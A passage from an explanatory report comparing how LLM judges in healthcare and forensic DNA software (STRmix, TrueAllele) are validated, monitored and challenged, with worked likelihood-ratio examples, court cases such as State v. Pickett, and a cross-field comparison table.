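Two reviews from 2026 cover the evidence on LLM judges in healthcare. In the larger one, mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues found 13 studies that reported how often a judge agreed with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In the ten studies that reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the median was 0.78.

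These figures depend heavily on how researchers measured agreement. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. In another, a judge that checked medical concepts had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary cases but 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts.

The other review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), covers 49 studies. Of these, 13 involved no human experts and 36 didn't test the judge for bias. None checked whether the judge's performance stayed stable over time, or whether the judge took account of a patient's circumstances, such as other medicines. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that a judge and the system it evaluates may share gaps in knowledge, in which case neither will notice the resulting errors.

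Li, Akhtar and colleagues' MedJUDGE framework sorts uses into three tiers by clinical risk. In the top tier, where an error could directly harm a patient, an institution would need several families of models, experts from several institutions and continuous monitoring. Some of the framework's calculations need checking. Li, Akhtar and colleagues estimate that if three judges each make errors independently in 15% of cases, at least one will be wrong in 39% of cases. They then say that correlated errors raise this figure, but their own formula lowers it to 19% at the correlation they assume. Correlation does lower the figure, because correlated errors tend to fall on the same cases.

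MedJUDGE also recommends tracking how often people override a judge, "with thresholds such as >15% triggering formal review". The article gives no study or calculation to support 15%. It describes the framework as conceptual and says institutions still need to test its requirements, so the figure is best read as an illustration.

The example exam shows why a fixed override rate can be a misleading trigger for formal review. In the earlier comparison of review designs, reviewers who saw the verdicts overturned about 6% of them when they reviewed every script, but 16% when they reviewed only fails. The second design would trigger a formal review and the first wouldn't, although the evaluator is the same. If the evaluator's error rate doubled to 28%, reviewers who checked every script would still overturn only about 11% of verdicts. A board should base its trigger on the normal override rate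 for its own review design, and separately measure how many errors reviewers miss.

### How software interprets a DNA mixture

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at about 20 places, called markers, where people differ in how often a short sequence repeats. Each person inherits one version of a marker from each parent, and the two may be the same. Equipment produces a chart of peaks. Their positions show which versions are present, and their heights show roughly how much of each there is. If several people touched a door handle, their peaks overlap. The process can also create small false peaks, and real peaks from someone who left little DNA may be missing.

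Probabilistic genotyping software, such as STRmix and TrueAllele, considers many combinations of versions that the contributors might have. It gives each combination a weight according to how well it would explain the peaks. It then calculates

likelihood ratio = P(peaks if the suspect contributed) / P(peaks if an unknown person contributed instead).

Suppose a knife carries DNA from the victim and one other person. After accounting for the victim, the software gives a weight of 0.8 to the other person having versions 15 and 17 of one marker. It gives 0.2 to their having version 15 twice, with the peak at 17 being false. The suspect has 15 and 17, as do 5% of the population, while 1% have 15 twice. For this marker,

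likelihood ratio = 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 19.

The peaks are therefore 19 times as likely if the suspect contributed. The software multiplies the ratios for all the markers, so ten markers with this result would give a combined ratio of about 6 trillion. Errors multiply too, so if each of the ten ratios were 10% too high, the combined ratio would be about 2.6 times the correct value.

A likelihood ratio isn't the probability that the suspect left the DNA. If the ratio is 1,000 but any of 100,000 people were equally likely to have left it before the DNA was compared, the probability that it was the suspect is only about 1%. A fail in the example exam is right only 60% of the time for a similar reason.

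### Testing DNA software

A developer first does developmental validation to show that the method works and where it stops working. Each laboratory then does its own internal validation with its own equipment, chemicals and settings. A court can exclude the evidence if a laboratory skips this second step. In People v. Hillary, a 2016 New York murder case, the judge excluded a STRmix result because the local laboratory hadn't done an internal validation.

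Laboratories can test forensic DNA software on mixtures they make from known people's DNA in known amounts. The software should give high likelihood ratios to people who contributed and low ratios to people who didn't. In theory, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, so a laboratory can compare a mixture with 100,000 non-contributors and check that no more than about 100 do. It can't check a ratio of 6 trillion this way, because that would take trillions of comparisons. Knowing who contributed also doesn't tell the laboratory what the correct ratio is. In one American case, STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant not having contributed, while TrueAllele gave one of more than a million.

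In 2016, the US president's council of science advisers found good evidence for forensic DNA software only on some mixtures of DNA from up to three people, and asked for more testing by groups independent of the developers. Laboratories later pooled their internal tests of one such program, STRmix, on 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three or more people. This is a large body of evidence, but STRmix's developers helped write the study.

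Such tests can miss faults that appear only in unusual cases. In 2015, the Courier-Mail, a newspaper in Queensland, Australia, reported that a coding error in STRmix had affected results in 60 criminal cases. The developers said the effect was minor. Even so, each laboratory should rerun a fixed set of known mixtures after every update and, when a fault is found, identify the past cases it could have affected.

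### State v. Pickett and access to source code

A defendant may want to check DNA software for coding errors before a court accepts its result. In State v. Pickett, New Jersey prosecutors used TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to DNA on a gun and a ski mask after a fatal shooting. His lawyers asked for the source code. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, called the code a trade secret, offered only a tightly restricted inspection, and argued that published validation studies were the proper way to judge the software. It also said that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

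The defence replied that validation can't show whether a program carries out its stated method correctly. In New York City, an expert who examined the code of the city's own DNA software had already found that it sometimes dropped data from its calculations without notifying users. In February 2021, a New Jersey appeals court granted the defence's experts access to the disputed code under a protective order limiting what they may disclose. Courts elsewhere in the United States have refused similar requests.

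The court's solution seems right, because testing and reading code find different faults, and a protective order deals with most of the commercial risk. The company's point about reading time is weak, since experts can search for the relevant functions and test them. But source code would be much less useful to someone challenging an LLM judge, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers. An expert helping a failed candidate would learn more by running altered versions of the candidate's script through the same version of the evaluator.

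### Five fields compared

The entries for hiring, banks, medicine and forensics mainly describe the United States.

| | Exams | Hiring | Banks | Medicine | Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference judgement | Examiner or expert panel, who can re-mark the script | Job performance, unknown for rejected applicants | Trading losses the next day; loan repayment, unknown for refused applicants | Later diagnosis, which treatment can change | Mixtures from known people, but no known correct ratio |
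| Independent testing | Mostly the board's own blind marking | Yearly bias audit in New York City, which doesn't measure accuracy | Validators separate from developers, with review by bank examiners | External validation, sometimes only after wide adoption | Validation by the developer and each laboratory; limited outside testing |
| Rules for updates | Mostly up to the board and its vendor | Few specific rules | Non-binding guidance on validation and monitoring | For FDA-regulated devices, a new application or an approved change plan for significant changes | Laboratory tests new versions before using them in cases |
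| Access for the person affected | Often a re-mark, sometimes for a fee | Notice in some places; seldom a human review | Reasons for a refusal, and correction of credit records | Medical records and a second opinion; seldom the model | Challenge in court, sometimes with access to source code |
| Penalty for error | Usually re-marking costs and bad publicity | Small fines for missing audits; discrimination lawsuits | More capital after too many trading exceptions; legal action over unlawful lending | Malpractice claims; FDA action over devices | Excluded evidence or an overturned conviction |
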